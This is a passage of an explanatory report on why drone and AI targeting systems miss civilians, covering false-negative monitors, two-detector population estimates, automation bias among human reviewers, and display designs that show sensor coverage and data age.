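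One proposal is to let the user choose how many false alarms to accept in order to avoid one miss. If the user accepts 10, the system keeps every possible object that has at least a 1 in 11 chance (9.1%) of being real. A commander could set this number openly, which would be better than inheriting a threshold from a developer. But the method depends on accurate probabilities. In fog, 17% of the possible objects near the 9.1% cut-off were real, so the system was underestimating their probability.

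The labelled images would have to show buildings, damage and light similar to those at the site of the proposed strike, filmed from a similar height, with people behaving as they do under attack. Images of intact streets in peacetime would not qualify. A military could film volunteers in a training village, but the volunteers may not hide as frightened families do.

### Alarms for missed people

Other software monitors a detector while it is running and raises an alarm when the detector may have failed. Some monitors check whether an image differs from those the detector learned from. Others are trained on examples in which the detector missed something, so that they can predict false negatives in new images.

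Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) compared the two in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*. Each monitor rejected images where it predicted that the detector had probably missed a person, with its false-alarm rate set to 5% on familiar photographs. The table gives the detector's recall on the remaining images. The unfamiliar images included cartoons, sketches, tattoos and scenes in bad weather.

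| Monitor | Familiar photographs | Unfamiliar images, on average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3% | 29.1% |
| Three detectors of unfamiliar inputs | 65.1–65.5% | 29.8–32.8% |
| Monitor trained to predict missed people | 84.5% | 34.2% |

The detectors of unfamiliar inputs barely helped with familiar photographs, which makes sense because an object detector can easily miss a small or half-hidden person in an ordinary street scene. The trained monitor did much better on familiar photographs but lost most of its advantage on unfamiliar ones. The paper's conclusion gives a recall of 85% for both kinds of image, which its results contradict. For bad weather, the category most relevant to drones, recall rose only from 66.1% to 71.4%.

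Each alarm also takes up the operator's time. Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, built a monitor for a detector that uses laser measurements from a car. The detector missed at least one road user in the strip ahead of the car in 918 of 6,019 test frames. When the monitor was sensitive enough to catch 95% of those frames, it also raised an alarm on 75.9% of the remaining frames.

This means the monitor raised an alarm on about 4,740 frames, or nearly four in five. About 46 of the remaining 1,275 frames, or 3.6%, contained a miss, compared with 15.3% overall. A frame without an alarm was therefore less likely to contain a miss, but few operators would keep responding to a warning that was on most of the time. Yatbaz and colleagues present the monitor as an extra signal that needs few resources, not as a safety system in its own right.

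They also tested whether the detector's confidence scores could reveal its misses. The scores did worse than guessing, probably because frames with misses tended to contain more objects and therefore had higher top scores. A missed object may not produce even a low-scoring candidate, so there may be no doubtful detection to check.

Earlier monitors learned to predict a detector's average accuracy on a frame, which can be high even when the detector misses an object. *LFA* (2026) instead labels a frame as an error if the detector missed any labelled object in it, which is a better training target for protecting civilians.

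Shi and colleagues give reasons for caution about asking a general AI model whether it has missed anyone. In one test, GPT-6.1, an OpenAI model, correctly listed all 173 shapes in an image but then gave totals that added up to 188. In another, models had to click on the right item in a screenshot. A second call to GPT-6.1 caught 17% of its misses, while a cheaper, different model caught 61% but flagged more items for checking. Screenshots are not drone video, but the result suggests that checking with a different model works better than asking the same one twice.

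### Comparing two detectors

Two detectors can check each other, and under the right conditions the overlap between their results also gives an estimate of how many people both missed.

Suppose detector A finds 40 people and detector B finds 30, and 24 people are in both sets. Together they have found 40 + 30 − 24 = 46. B's 30 people serve as a test of A, which found 24 of them, or 80%. If A also found 80% of everyone at the site, its 40 people are 80% of 50. The general formula is:

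estimated total = (found by A × found by B) ÷ found by both

Here it gives 40 × 30 / 24 = 50, so both detectors have missed about 4 people. This is an ingenious result, because nothing in either output points to those 4 people. Biologists have long used the formula to count animals. Dulce Rubio, Kennedy and Jewell (2026), in *Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates*, list its assumptions:

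- Nobody arrives or leaves between the two searches.
- Everyone has the same chance of detection, and that chance is above zero.
- Whether A finds a person does not affect whether B does.
- Nobody makes a mistake in matching the people on the two lists.

If another 30 people are in a basement that neither detector can see, A still finds 40, B finds 30, and 24 are in both sets. The estimate is still 50, but the true number is 80. The detectors appear to have found 46 of the 50 people at the site (92%), but they have found 46 of 80 (58%).

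The margin of error does not show that the estimate is too low. *What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026) sets out a version of the formula for small samples, which gives an estimate of 49.8 and a 95% range of about 44 to 55. The true figure of 80 is far outside that range. The range reflects only chance variation in what the two detectors found, and further detections from the same cameras, however many, would not move it towards 80.

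The estimate can also be too low for people outdoors. Suppose 100 people are outdoors, half in plain view and half keeping still under trees. Each detector finds 90% of those in plain view and 10% of those under the trees. Each finds 50 people, with 41 in common, so the formula gives 50 × 50 / 41, or 61. People who are hard for one detector to find are usually hard for the other, so the overlap makes both detectors seem to miss fewer people than they do. Failing to match people found by both detectors has the opposite effect. If the software failed to match 4 of the 24 people in the first example, the estimate would rise from 50 to 60.

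Wildlife researchers have names for the two problems. According to *Refining estimates of availability bias to improve assessments of the conservation status*, Marsh and Sinclair used "perception bias" for animals that observers could have seen but missed, and "availability bias" for animals that were under water. A second observer helps to measure only perception bias. *Drone images afford more detections of marine wildlife than real-time observers* calculates the chance that at least one of two observers sees a group of dugongs (large sea mammals) that is available to be seen as 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂), where p₁ and p₂ are each observer's chance. In the example with 50 people, chances of 80% and 60% give the same 92% as before, but only for people who are available to be seen.

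Perception bias alone can be large. In one set of aerial surveys in *Errors in aerial survey count data*, an observer missed about 36% of what another observer on the same side of the aircraft recorded. *Combining Artificial Intelligence and Local Ecological Knowledge* used software to count a herd of buffalo on video. The count was based on 2,972 tracks, and reviewers then found about 680 animals that the software had missed. When two reviewers checked each other's work on eight clips, the overlap formula put one reviewer's chance of detecting a buffalo the software had missed at 100%. Even so, both reviewers would have missed any animal that the herd hid from the camera.

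Correcting for availability requires separate, recent evidence. Delaney, Harms and Dinsmore (2025), in *Method matters*, used thermal drones to check spotlight counts of deer. The share of deer in forest that the spotlight survey could not sample rose from almost nothing to more than 50% as the leaves came out in spring. The share of people indoors can change much faster, with the time of day or the start of shelling. If planners knew that 62.5% of the people at the invented site were outdoors, they could divide 50 by 0.625 and get the correct total of 80. But they would have to learn that percentage from residents or another source that could show who was indoors.

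Running more detectors on the same video does not solve this. Nagao and Machida (2026) point out in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* that no voting rule can recover an object that every detector missed. A list of residents from local aid workers would be a better second source than another neural network, because it could include people in the basement. Dulce Rubio and colleagues used more varied sources of this kind, three lists of the dead, to estimate the death toll in Gaza up to June 2024 at 59,441, about 26% above the official count. Their method still cannot account for a person who had no chance of appearing on any list.

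### What each method leaves out

Civilians can go undetected because they are under cover or outside the sensor footprint, because the data are wrong, or because nobody notices them even though they are in view. The table shows which of these four problems each method does not address.

| Method | What it can report | Main assumption | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage grid | Which places a camera saw, when and in what detail | The camera position and the model of the site are correct | Wrong data; people in view whom nobody noticed |
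| Density of undetected objects | The expected number of undetected people in each place | The arrival rates and detection chances are correct | Wrong data |
| Conformal risk control | A limit on the average share of labelled people missed | The labelled images resemble the site | Cover; places outside the footprint; wrong data |
| False-negative monitor | Images in which the detector has probably missed someone | The training images resemble the site | Cover; places outside the footprint; wrong data |
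| Two-detector estimate | The number of people that the detectors could have found | Misses are independent, and everyone is detectable | Cover; places outside the footprint; wrong data if both sources are cameras |

The experiments described here used simulations, road scenes, photographs, screenshots and animal surveys, and none was a military trial. The closest military link is that Saab, a Swedish defence company, helped fund Boström-Rost and colleagues' simulation. Armed forces may have tested such methods without publishing the results.

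A coverage grid would probably be the easiest of the five to adopt, because it needs neither labelled images nor a guess about how many people are present. It would need a layer for every floor and basement. If nobody knows whether a house has a basement, the grid should show that as unknown too.

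## Why reviewers rarely catch what a system leaves out

Coverage grids deal with places no camera has seen, but when a camera has recorded someone the detector did not mark, a reviewer still has to notice that person. People with an automated aid are often worse at this than people without one. Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for two kinds of error. In an omission error, someone overlooks a problem because an aid did not flag it. In a commission error, someone follows a wrong alert, for example by accepting a "fighter" label on a farmer. Most recent studies measure commission errors, so their results are of little use for estimating how often a reviewer would miss an unmarked civilian.

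### Misses by people who have an aid

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people who did a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the instruments. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA on what appears to be the same experiment, describes eighty students who steered with a joystick while watching gauges and a map for events that required a button press. Half had the computer aid, which announced events and recommended a response. These students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

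The table shows the average number of correct responses. The last figure for wrong advice follows from the report's totals.

| What the aid did | Events | Correct with the aid | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced the event correctly | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Did not announce the event | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Gave wrong advice | 6 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the unannounced events, compared with 3% for students without it, so the events themselves were easy to notice. The aided students thought the aid caught about 81% of events, when it caught 94%, so they did not have blind faith in it. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges tended to miss more. The Central Command staff who reportedly expected Maven to flag old intelligence may have relied on software in the same way.

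Even so, the group with the aid did better overall, because it gained more on announced events than it lost on the others. The aid increased correct responses by about 0.13 for each event it announced correctly and reduced them by about 0.38 for each event it missed. At those rates, and leaving wrong advice aside, an aid that missed more than about a quarter of events would do more harm than good. Most of the person detectors tested on aerial images missed over a third of the people. Users would probably trust such a poor aid less and look harder, so a quarter is only a rough guide.

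Professionals can make the same error. In *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) gave 20 British mammogram readers 60 cases, half of them with cancer, along with marks from software that highlights suspicious areas. The researchers chose the cases so that the software failed on 20 of the 30 cancers. Another 19 readers judged the same cases without the software. The table shows the share of cancers that each group sent for further tests.

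| What the software did | Readers with the software | Readers without it |
|---|---|---|
| Marked the cancer | 81% | 90% |
| Marked only other places | 53% | 66% |
| Marked nothing | 21% | 46% |

The researchers could not assign readers to the groups at random, so the groups may have differed in skill. Readers with the software did 9 points worse even on cancers it had marked, although this difference was not statistically significant. If it does reflect a difference in skill, the software could account for only about 16 of the 25 points in the last row. Six of the cancers were probably invisible on the films. Without them, the last row becomes 33% and 54%, still a gap of 21 points.

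Alberdi and colleagues suggest that readers may have searched an unmarked film less thoroughly, or may have seen something suspicious and taken the lack of a mark as reassurance. An analyst could likewise dismiss a small shape in a courtyard, reasoning that the software would have put a box around it if it were a person.

The readers also didn't seem to notice how poor the software had become. All 20 had used it in an earlier trial, where it missed about a third of cancers instead of two-thirds. Ten answered a questionnaire afterwards, and five said the marks were more useful this time because fewer were distracting. In the earlier trial, the software had no significant effect on readers' average performance, so the harm seems to have come from software that failed more often than its users expected. The same could happen when a military uses a detector in a new region.

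### Marked targets and rare ones

An aid can also cause misses by drawing attention to something else. In *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues* (Yeh, Wickens and Seagull, 1998), 16 people, 8 of them Army personnel, searched virtual hills for tanks, soldiers and land mines. An arrow on the display pointed to every tank and half of the mines. One search in ten also included a nuclear device, which never had an arrow. The device stood out more from the background than the other targets, and participants were told to report it first.

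Participants found almost all of the tanks and soldiers. They found the nuclear device 72% of the time when it was near an unmarked soldier, but only 53% of the time when it was near a tank marked with an arrow. The arrows did help with the objects they pointed to, since participants found marked mines much faster than unmarked ones and about as reliably.

Each search ended when the participant reported an object, so someone who followed the arrow and reported the tank had no further chance to find the device. The loss might be smaller for a reviewer, who can keep looking after checking the marked targets, but only if the reviewer has the time and a reason to continue.

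The nuclear device was also rare, and people tend to miss a larger share of rare targets than of common ones, which is called the low-prevalence effect. The experiment does not isolate this effect, because the device also looked different from the other targets, but its higher contrast should have made it easier to see.

The effect arises partly because people stop searching sooner after many searches that found nothing, and partly because they want stronger evidence before they report something unusual. Suppose a blurred shape is ten times as likely to appear on video when a child is present as when no child is. If half of all sites have a child, there is a 91% chance that a child is present when the shape appears. If only 1 site in 50 has a child, the chance is 17%. An analyst who reports only what is probably a child would report the shape in the first case and dismiss it in the second,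 even though a 17% chance is ample reason to delay a strike. The unnoticed child in the Kabul video was a similarly blurred figure.

CNA found that most decision-makers had expected no civilian harm, which suggests that reviewers think of undetected civilians as rare. But reviewers don't learn about the civilians whom nobody detects, so these civilians may be more common than they seem. Tests can also overstate how well people perform. Half of the cases in the mammogram study contained cancer, far more than in routine screening, and Alberdi and colleagues cite other research in which the frequency of disease influenced radiologists' judgments.

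### Newer AI tools and experienced users

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), automation bias also occurs with AI, and its size seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable the user is. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. The evidence was much weaker when experts did tasks from their own work. Many of the other participants were online workers, who had little reason to check the AI's advice carefully.

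Experience also helps people reject wrong alerts. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers judged brain scans on which AI had marked harmless features as possible aneurysms. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of these scans as unremarkable without the AI, but only 23% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable in both cases.

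*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues in which experience only partly protected radiologists from being misled. When radiologists saw a wrong rating that they believed came from AI, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among the least experienced and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

Both studies tested wrong advice. The closest recent evidence on omissions is *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), in which four radiologists reviewed mammograms after seeing the marks of a first reader, either an AI system or another radiologist. They rejected 193 of the first readers' 394 false alarms (49%), but found the cancer in only 20 of the 52 readings where the first reader had missed it (38%).

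These figures combine AI and human first readers. The study had no group that read the mammograms without marks, so it doesn't show whether the marks made people search less. The radiologists were about twice as likely to correct an error by the AI as one by a colleague, but mostly because they rejected the AI's false alarms.

It is unclear whether current AI has made omission errors less common. A better detector misses fewer people, but it may also give the reviewer less reason to look for those it misses. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review which found that people make more automation-bias errors with an aid that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies.

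### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to have reviewers study the image before they see the software's marks. Telling them to do this may not be enough. The mammogram readers had been told to study the films first, but those with the software still missed more of the unmarked cancers. A stricter procedure would hide the marks until the reviewer had recorded everyone they could see.

The workstation in *Using computer-aided detection in mammography as a decision support* shows a software finding only where the reader chooses to check. This keeps the reader's search independent, but the software cannot point out anything the reader never noticed. For finding civilians, revealing all the software's findings after the reviewer's first look would be better.

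If a reviewer spent 10 minutes searching each site before seeing the software's results, 30 sites would take an extra five hours. But the reviewer and the software would then produce separate lists of people, and applying the overlap formula to these lists could give an estimate of how many visible people both had missed.

In the one experiment that directly tested adding a second person, pairs did not do significantly better than people working alone. Skitka had 144 students do the flight task with the aid, 48 of them alone and the rest in pairs. On average they missed 1.85 of the 6 unannounced events, or 31%. If two people had each missed 31% of the events independently, a pair would have missed only about 10%.

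The second student in each pair also had 75 multiplication problems to solve, so this experiment, like the others, did not test a reviewer whose only task was to look for what the aid missed. Such a reviewer might have helped in Kabul. The arrangement would require one more analyst for every hour of watching, preferably working from video without the software's marks.

In the same experiment, some students were trained with an explanation of omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. They made an average of 2.59 commission errors out of a possible 6, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they made about as many omission errors as everyone else. Adding the word "Verify" to each announcement had no significant effect on either kind of error. The reminder could hardly have reduced omission errors, because it appeared only when the aid announced something.

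Training analysts on real examples of a detector's misses might work better than a general warning. They could learn, for instance, that a particular detector often misses people who keep still. Sossavi and colleagues gave their second readers a 30-minute session with ten sample cases and a summary of the AI's common failures. The session took little time, but every reader attended it, so its benefit is unknown.

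They also tested whether second readers correct more errors when told who made the first reading. The reported share of errors corrected rose from 13.6% to 19.1%. Telling them would take almost no effort, but the size of the gain is uncertain because the paper's table implies that readers corrected about 48% of errors overall.

Making people accountable has had mixed results. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that imposing accountability on airline pilots did not significantly change their performance. Pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

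There is good reason to plant test cases among the recordings that reviewers check, although none of these studies tried this as a remedy. Each test case would be a recording in which the detector has missed some people and the organisers know how many are visible. The reviewer would treat it as an ordinary file and learn afterwards whom they had overlooked. Reviewers would then encounter detector misses more often and get the feedback that the mammogram readers lacked when their software got worse.

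If 1 file in 20 were planted, reviewing would take about 5% longer. The results would give a rough measure of each reviewer's recall. A reviewer who found 18 of 30 planted people would score 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 42% to 78%. The organisers would have to keep planted files away from commanders who might mistake them for real nominations.

### Evidence from the military

The best recent military study concerns wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and 702 members of the public of similar age and education to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants gave an answer, received advice from a supposed AI or human analyst, and could then change their answer. On the easier images, cadets switched to the AI's wrong answer in 3.9% of trials, and the public did so in 9.0%.

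The estimates were 8% and 18% when counting only trials with wrong AI advice and adjusting for differences such as skill in the practice rounds. The cadets' training may explain this gap, but the study could not prove it. The study also could not test omission errors, because participants could change an answer only after receiving advice. Among the studies described here, the only direct military evidence on unmarked targets comes from the eight Army personnel who searched for the nuclear device.

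Military reviewers have more at stake than students in a flight simulator and know their work better, which should make them more careful. But they may also have less time per case than a radiologist, and they get worse feedback. A biopsy or a later mammogram usually shows whether a patient had cancer, whereas a reviewer may never learn that a strike killed someone the file did not mention. Military reviewers probably also search less for things their software does not mark, but figures such as 41% for students are not reliable estimates of how often analysts miss people.

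## Showing coverage limits and data age on the screen

Studies of automation bias suggest that people search less carefully where software has marked nothing. One remedy is to mark the places no sensor has observed.

### What a reviewer needs beside a nomination

To judge whether anyone has looked for civilians, a reviewer would need:

- a map showing which parts of the site a sensor observed, when, and how much ground each pixel covered
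- a distinct mark, such as hatching, for places that no source has observed, including rooms and basements
- the occupancy estimate as a range, not a single number
- the source of that estimate and the age of its oldest input

The map has to show how detailed the imagery is, because an image can cover a place without being sharp enough to show a person. *Improving Drone Imagery For Computer Vision/Machine Learning in Wilderness Search and Rescue* (2023) describes rescue teams that quickly map a search area with a drone because satellite images may be out of date. The drone map helps them find roads and trails, but it generally won't show a missing person unless they are in the open and wearing bright clothes.

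The date on a screen can make data look newer than it is. Software that multiplies an old census count by this morning's phone data could stamp the result with today's date. A "last reviewed" date can mislead too. A letter from the Office of Senator Schiff (2026) cites reports that the Minab site was reviewed several more times in the years after an analyst noted the school, while the targeting database stayed unchanged. A screen showing only the latest review date could have made the file look current. A better stamp would show when someone last compared the record with the site and what they used for the comparison.

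A range matters most when it crosses a threshold. Suppose the casualty estimate is 5, the range is 2 to 30, and anything above 10 needs senior approval. A reviewer who sees only the 5 will treat the case as routine. Showing the range gives the reviewer a reason to refer it for senior approval.

### Mapping how well a camera saw the ground

Morse, Engh and Goodrich (2010), in *UAV Video Coverage Quality Maps and Prioritized Indexing*, built a map of this kind for small drones that search for people lost in the wilderness. Their software matches each video frame to a terrain model and works out which points on the ground the camera could see. It then gives each point a score between 0 and 1, which they call "see-ability":

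score for one view = cos(angle) ÷ (1 + distance ÷ scale)

The angle is 0° when the camera points at the ground head-on, and the scale is a constant in the tens of metres. With a scale of 50 metres, a view straight down from 100 metres scores 1 ÷ 3, or 0.33. A view from 200 metres at an angle of 60° scores 0.5 ÷ 5, or 0.10.

To combine several views, the software treats each score as a rough chance of detection and calculates the chance that at least one view succeeds. Repeating the same view raises this result too much, so Morse and colleagues offer a second version that multiplies each score by the compass angle between that view and the most similar other view, divided by 180°. The table applies both versions to views that each score 0.33.

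| Views of one point | Combined score, ignoring direction | Combined score, allowing for direction |
|---|---|---|
| Ten from exactly the same direction | 0.98 | 0 |
| Two from opposite sides | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Ten from evenly spaced directions | 0.98 | 0.50 |

The second version also has flaws. It scores ten identical views at zero, even though the first one is useful. It also scores ten evenly spaced views below two opposite ones, because each of the ten has a close neighbour. A military version would need a better rule, such as counting the best view from each of eight directions.

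The other features would suit a strike file. The map can highlight hidden ground so that a team knows to search it another way. Old coverage can expire after a set time or fade. When a user clicks on a point, the software lists every clip that shows it and shades each by quality. A second map shows which ground the user has already watched on video and which footage they have yet to watch. With both maps, a reviewer could distinguish a courtyard that nobody filmed from one whose drone footage nobody watched.

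To test the score, Morse and colleagues showed 18 volunteers 82 frames for two seconds each. They had inserted a figure in a red shirt and blue jeans into 52 of the frames. The correlation between the score and the volunteers' performance was 0.56, so the score accounted for about 31% of the variation. Volunteers said that the background behind the figure often mattered more. These results reasonably support using the score as a rough guide, at least for people in bright clothes, but they do not show that searchers with the map find more people or make better decisions.

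### Mapping where a missing person could still be

Search planners also map the chance that a missing person is in each place, and redraw the map after every failed search. The US Coast Guard has used a system called SAROPS for this since January 2007. *Search and Rescue Optimal Planning System* (Kratzke, Stone and Frost, 2010) explains that it simulates thousands of paths the person might have taken and colours the map from red (likely) to blue (unlikely). After a failed search, the system multiplies the probability of each path by the chance that the searchers would have missed someone on it, then rescales the probabilities so they add up to 100%. The Coast Guard uses SAROPS every day, according to *An Overboard Long Island Lobsterman*, a page by Metron, the company that developed much of the system.

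SAROPS also accounts for some people being harder to find than others. Suppose a missing sailor in the search area is equally likely to be in a raft or in the water, and a search detects 90% of rafts but only 30% of swimmers. After a failed search, the chance that the sailor is in the water rises from 50% to 0.35 ÷ (0.35 + 0.05), or 88%. A strike display could likewise treat people outdoors and people under a roof as separate groups.

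Drone systems use similar maps. *Terrain-Aware Thompson Sampling for Multi-Drone Search and Rescue* (2026) divides the ground into 30-metre cells and colours them from yellow to red by the probability that the missing person is there. In the rescue interface in *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (2025), the operator can adjust the probability and search difficulty set for each area. An analyst who had heard that families were sheltering in a cellar could raise the probability for that area. According to *Dynamic UAV-based search operations using probabilistic diffusion modeling* (2026), which concerns people lost overboard, a simple update of the probabilities after each look does not account for people drifting back into water the drone has already searched.

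These search-and-rescue maps would need two changes before anyone used them to check a strike. First, they should show the expected number of people in each cell. Rescuers usually know how many people are missing, so one missing person's chances of being in each cell can add up to 100%, but at a strike site the number of people is unknown and may be zero. Second, the maps should show which cells have been searched, because the colours do not. A yellow cell may be one that a drone searched thoroughly, or one that planners thought from the start was unlikely to contain anyone.

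In the search for Air France Flight 447, some of the coverage turned out to be worth very little. The aircraft crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 with 228 people aboard. Two ships listened for its flight recorders' beacons for 31 days and heard nothing. Sonar searches elsewhere also failed. French investigators then asked Stone, Keller and colleagues to map where the wreck could still be, which *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* (2014) describes.

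The team estimated a 77% chance that the ships would have heard a beacon within 1,730 metres, after allowing for the possibility that the crash had destroyed both beacons. If the team had started with a 50% chance that the wreck was in the area where the ships had listened, the silence would have cut that to (0.5 × 0.23) ÷ (0.5 × 0.23 + 0.5), or 19%. But if neither beacon was working, the silence would not have been evidence, and the chance would have stayed at 50%.

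Stone and colleagues doubted the beacons, so they drew a second map that assumed both had failed. In 2011 searchers found the wreck within a week. It was in a likely area on the second map, which the ships had thoroughly covered in 2009. A recovered beacon gave no signal when investigators tested it with a charged battery.

A strike display could offer the same choice of assumptions, with one map that assumes anyone present is outdoors and another that assumes they are indoors. If eight hours of drone video leave the second map unchanged, the reviewer can see that the video has established little about people indoors.

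### Whether people look harder when they see the gaps

Trials in stomach endoscopy come closer to testing how such displays affect their users. Doctors examining the stomach with a camera can easily overlook part of the lining. *Artificial intelligence-assisted esophagogastroduodenoscopy improves procedure quality for endoscopists* reports that an expert reviewed 50 examinations, most by trainees, and found that the doctors had missed an average of 24% of the sites they should have inspected. Software can recognise which sites the camera has shown and alert the doctor to the rest.

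Doctors with such software do look at more of the stomach. *Current Status of Artificial Intelligence-Based Computer-Assisted Diagnosis Systems for Gastric Cancer* reports a randomised trial in which doctors missed 5.9% of sites with a system called WISENSE and 22.5% without it. For a trial of its successor, ENDOANGEL, at several hospitals, the review gives 5.4% and 9.8%, but these figures are probably average numbers of missed sites, not percentages. *Randomized Controlled Trials of Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Practice* reports that doctors in that trial missed a typical site in 21% of patients with the software and 38.9% without it, which would fit averages of 5.4 and 9.8 missed sites out of about 26. Doctors with the software also took longer, 5.4 minutes instead of 4.4.

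It is less clear that seeing more of the stomach helps doctors find more growths. *Endoscopic Diagnosis of Chronic Atrophic Gastritis and Early Gastric Cancer* reports that in the largest trial, with 29,514 patients, software cut the average number of blind spots from 2.52 to 1.07. Doctors found tumours or precancerous growths in 1.42% of patients with the software and 1.25% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In a smaller trial, AI assistance cut the share of growths missed from 27.3% to 6.1%, but such software may also point out suspicious spots, so better coverage may not explain the gain. *Screening strategies for the early detection of non-cardia gastric cancer* reports that in 2026 its expert panel could not agree on whether to recommend AI-assisted endoscopy for routine use.

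A doctor who learns of a missed spot can turn the camera towards it within seconds, but a reviewer may have no drone to send, and a drone could not see into a basement. A coverage display would therefore do little unless reviewers could request another source or delay the strike while they waited for one.

### Ignored shading, confusing colours and clutter

In a town, nearly every file would include rooms that no sensor has observed. If 95 of 100 files carry the same hatching, reviewers will probably learn to ignore it. Repeating the word "Verify" made no significant difference in the flight task. A display could reserve its strongest mark for buildings that no source has recent information about, and name those buildings in words.

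Colours can also confuse people who move between systems. On the coverage map by Morse and colleagues, red marks ground that the camera covered well. In SAROPS, red marks places where the missing person is likely to be, which are often poorly searched. On the Israeli military's map of Gaza, green marked relatively empty areas. Using hatching for "not observed" would avoid giving red or green another meaning.

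Screen space is also limited. The US military's Maven system has replaced "six, eight, ten" other systems for analysing data, according to *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026). A coverage map would have to share the screen with whatever those systems used to show. Designers could put the map behind a button, but a reviewer who does not suspect a gap has no reason to press it. A single line of text, such as "east building: no view of any entrance", would take up little room and could stay visible.

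### A label, an alert or a block

Software can warn about a gap with a passive label, an alert the reviewer must dismiss, or a block on approval. A block would stay in place until someone supplied newer evidence or recorded a reason for going ahead.

A label adds almost no time to a review, so it can appear on every file, even when troops are under fire, but it is also the easiest warning to overlook. An alert forces the reviewer to respond, though people who see many alerts can dismiss them out of habit. According to a CNN report carried by KEYT, commanders bypassed warnings before the Minab strike, and the strike was still approved. It is unclear whether bypassing a warning left any record.

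A block is harder to ignore, but it causes delay. Even ten minutes would have seemed dangerous to the team in Kabul, which feared a car bomb. An hour's delay usually matters much less when the target is a building that has stood in the same place for years.

Blocks can also become routine. Suppose a military has 1,000 target nominations, 20 of which rely on a wrong record, and each check takes an hour. A broad rule blocks every file with a record more than a year old, while a narrow rule also requires that a public source describe the building differently.

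| | Broad rule | Narrow rule |
|---|---|---|
| Files blocked | 400 | 50 |
| Wrong records among them | 20 | 14 |
| Hours needed to check them all | 400 | 50 |
| Wrong records found if staff check every blocked file | 20 | 14 |
| Wrong records found if staff override 90% at random | 2 | About 1 |

The broad rule is clearly better with enough staff. But in a team of 20, each person would need 20 hours to check the 400 files under that rule, and only 1 in 20 files would be wrong. Under pressure, the team might override most of the blocks. Under the narrow rule, the same team could check all 50 files in two and a half hours per person and find 14 errors, but the rule would miss a school that no public source mentions.

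An override record should include who went ahead, when, which gap they accepted and why. Somebody outside the team should read a sample every week. If staff override 90% of blocks, either the rule is too broad or they are skipping necessary checks, and rereading the sampled records would help show which. Investigators could also use the record after a strike. A commander in a hurry could still type "urgent" every time, and some people may feel that typing a reason has fulfilled their responsibility.

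Blocks seem sensible for planned strikes on buildings that nobody has checked recently, and alerts for cases where an estimate's range crosses an approval threshold. Labels could cover everything else, including strikes in defence of troops under attack. Exercises with planted errors would show how many of them each kind of warning catches and how much time it takes.

### What militaries have and what others propose

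The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* states that targeting support systems can already flag how recent their data are and prompt further checks, such as obtaining a newer satellite image. The institute blames a failure to configure these functions properly. But CNN's sources said that alerts did appear, so the problem may have been how people responded to them more than how the functions were configured.

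Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven after the strike, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg report. Besides the new checks for inconsistent intelligence, Maven now helps analysts judge whether a building is in military or civilian use. The military has added more public information and tightened its procedures for refreshing planned targets. Maven still cannot correct the authoritative database, so a wrong record can return in the next file unless someone corrects it in the database.

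| Feature | Status |
|---|---|
| Alerts about old intelligence | In use before the Minab strike, according to CNN's sources |
| Flags for inconsistent intelligence in Maven | Added after the strike, according to Bloomberg |
| Automatic comparison with public maps | Proposed by some targeting experts |
| Map of the chance that a missing person is in each place | In daily use for rescue at sea |
| Map of how well video covered the ground | Research prototype for wilderness rescue |

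The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that the Pentagon has since announced an AI agent initiative, which the publication sees as a step towards automatic comparison with public maps. None of the reported changes to Maven would show a reviewer which parts of a site the sensors had observed.

Lane and Shiotani, writing for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, discuss a policy direction that "presence of civilians is assumed". On an ordinary screen, the estimate of civilians stays at zero until someone has evidence to raise it. A display could apply the policy by treating every unobserved building as occupied until a source indicated otherwise, so the reviewer would need evidence to lower the estimate.

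### One site on two screens

Suppose planners nominate a warehouse for a night attack. A college with 9,000 square feet of floor space is next to it. The table shows what a reviewer would see on a plain display and on one that includes coverage and data age.

| | Plain display | Coverage-aware display |
|---|---|---|
| People outdoors | None detected | None detected between 2:10 and 2:30 p.m. today, at 5 cm per pixel |
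| College's east door | No entry | Not observed, hidden behind the warehouse |
| College's rooms | No entry | Not observed by any source |
| People in the college at night | 0 | 0–180 |
| Source of the estimate | No entry | Low figure: standard density for a college at night. High figure: 20 displaced people per 1,000 square feet |
| Data age | Updated today | Latest image of the college: 8 months. Last check of its use: 14 months |

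A reviewer who sees the plain display has no reason to object, and attacking at night even looks like a precaution. With the other display, the obvious questions are whether displaced people have reached this district in the past 14 months, whether a drone can watch the east door this evening, and whether anyone knows somebody who lives near the college.

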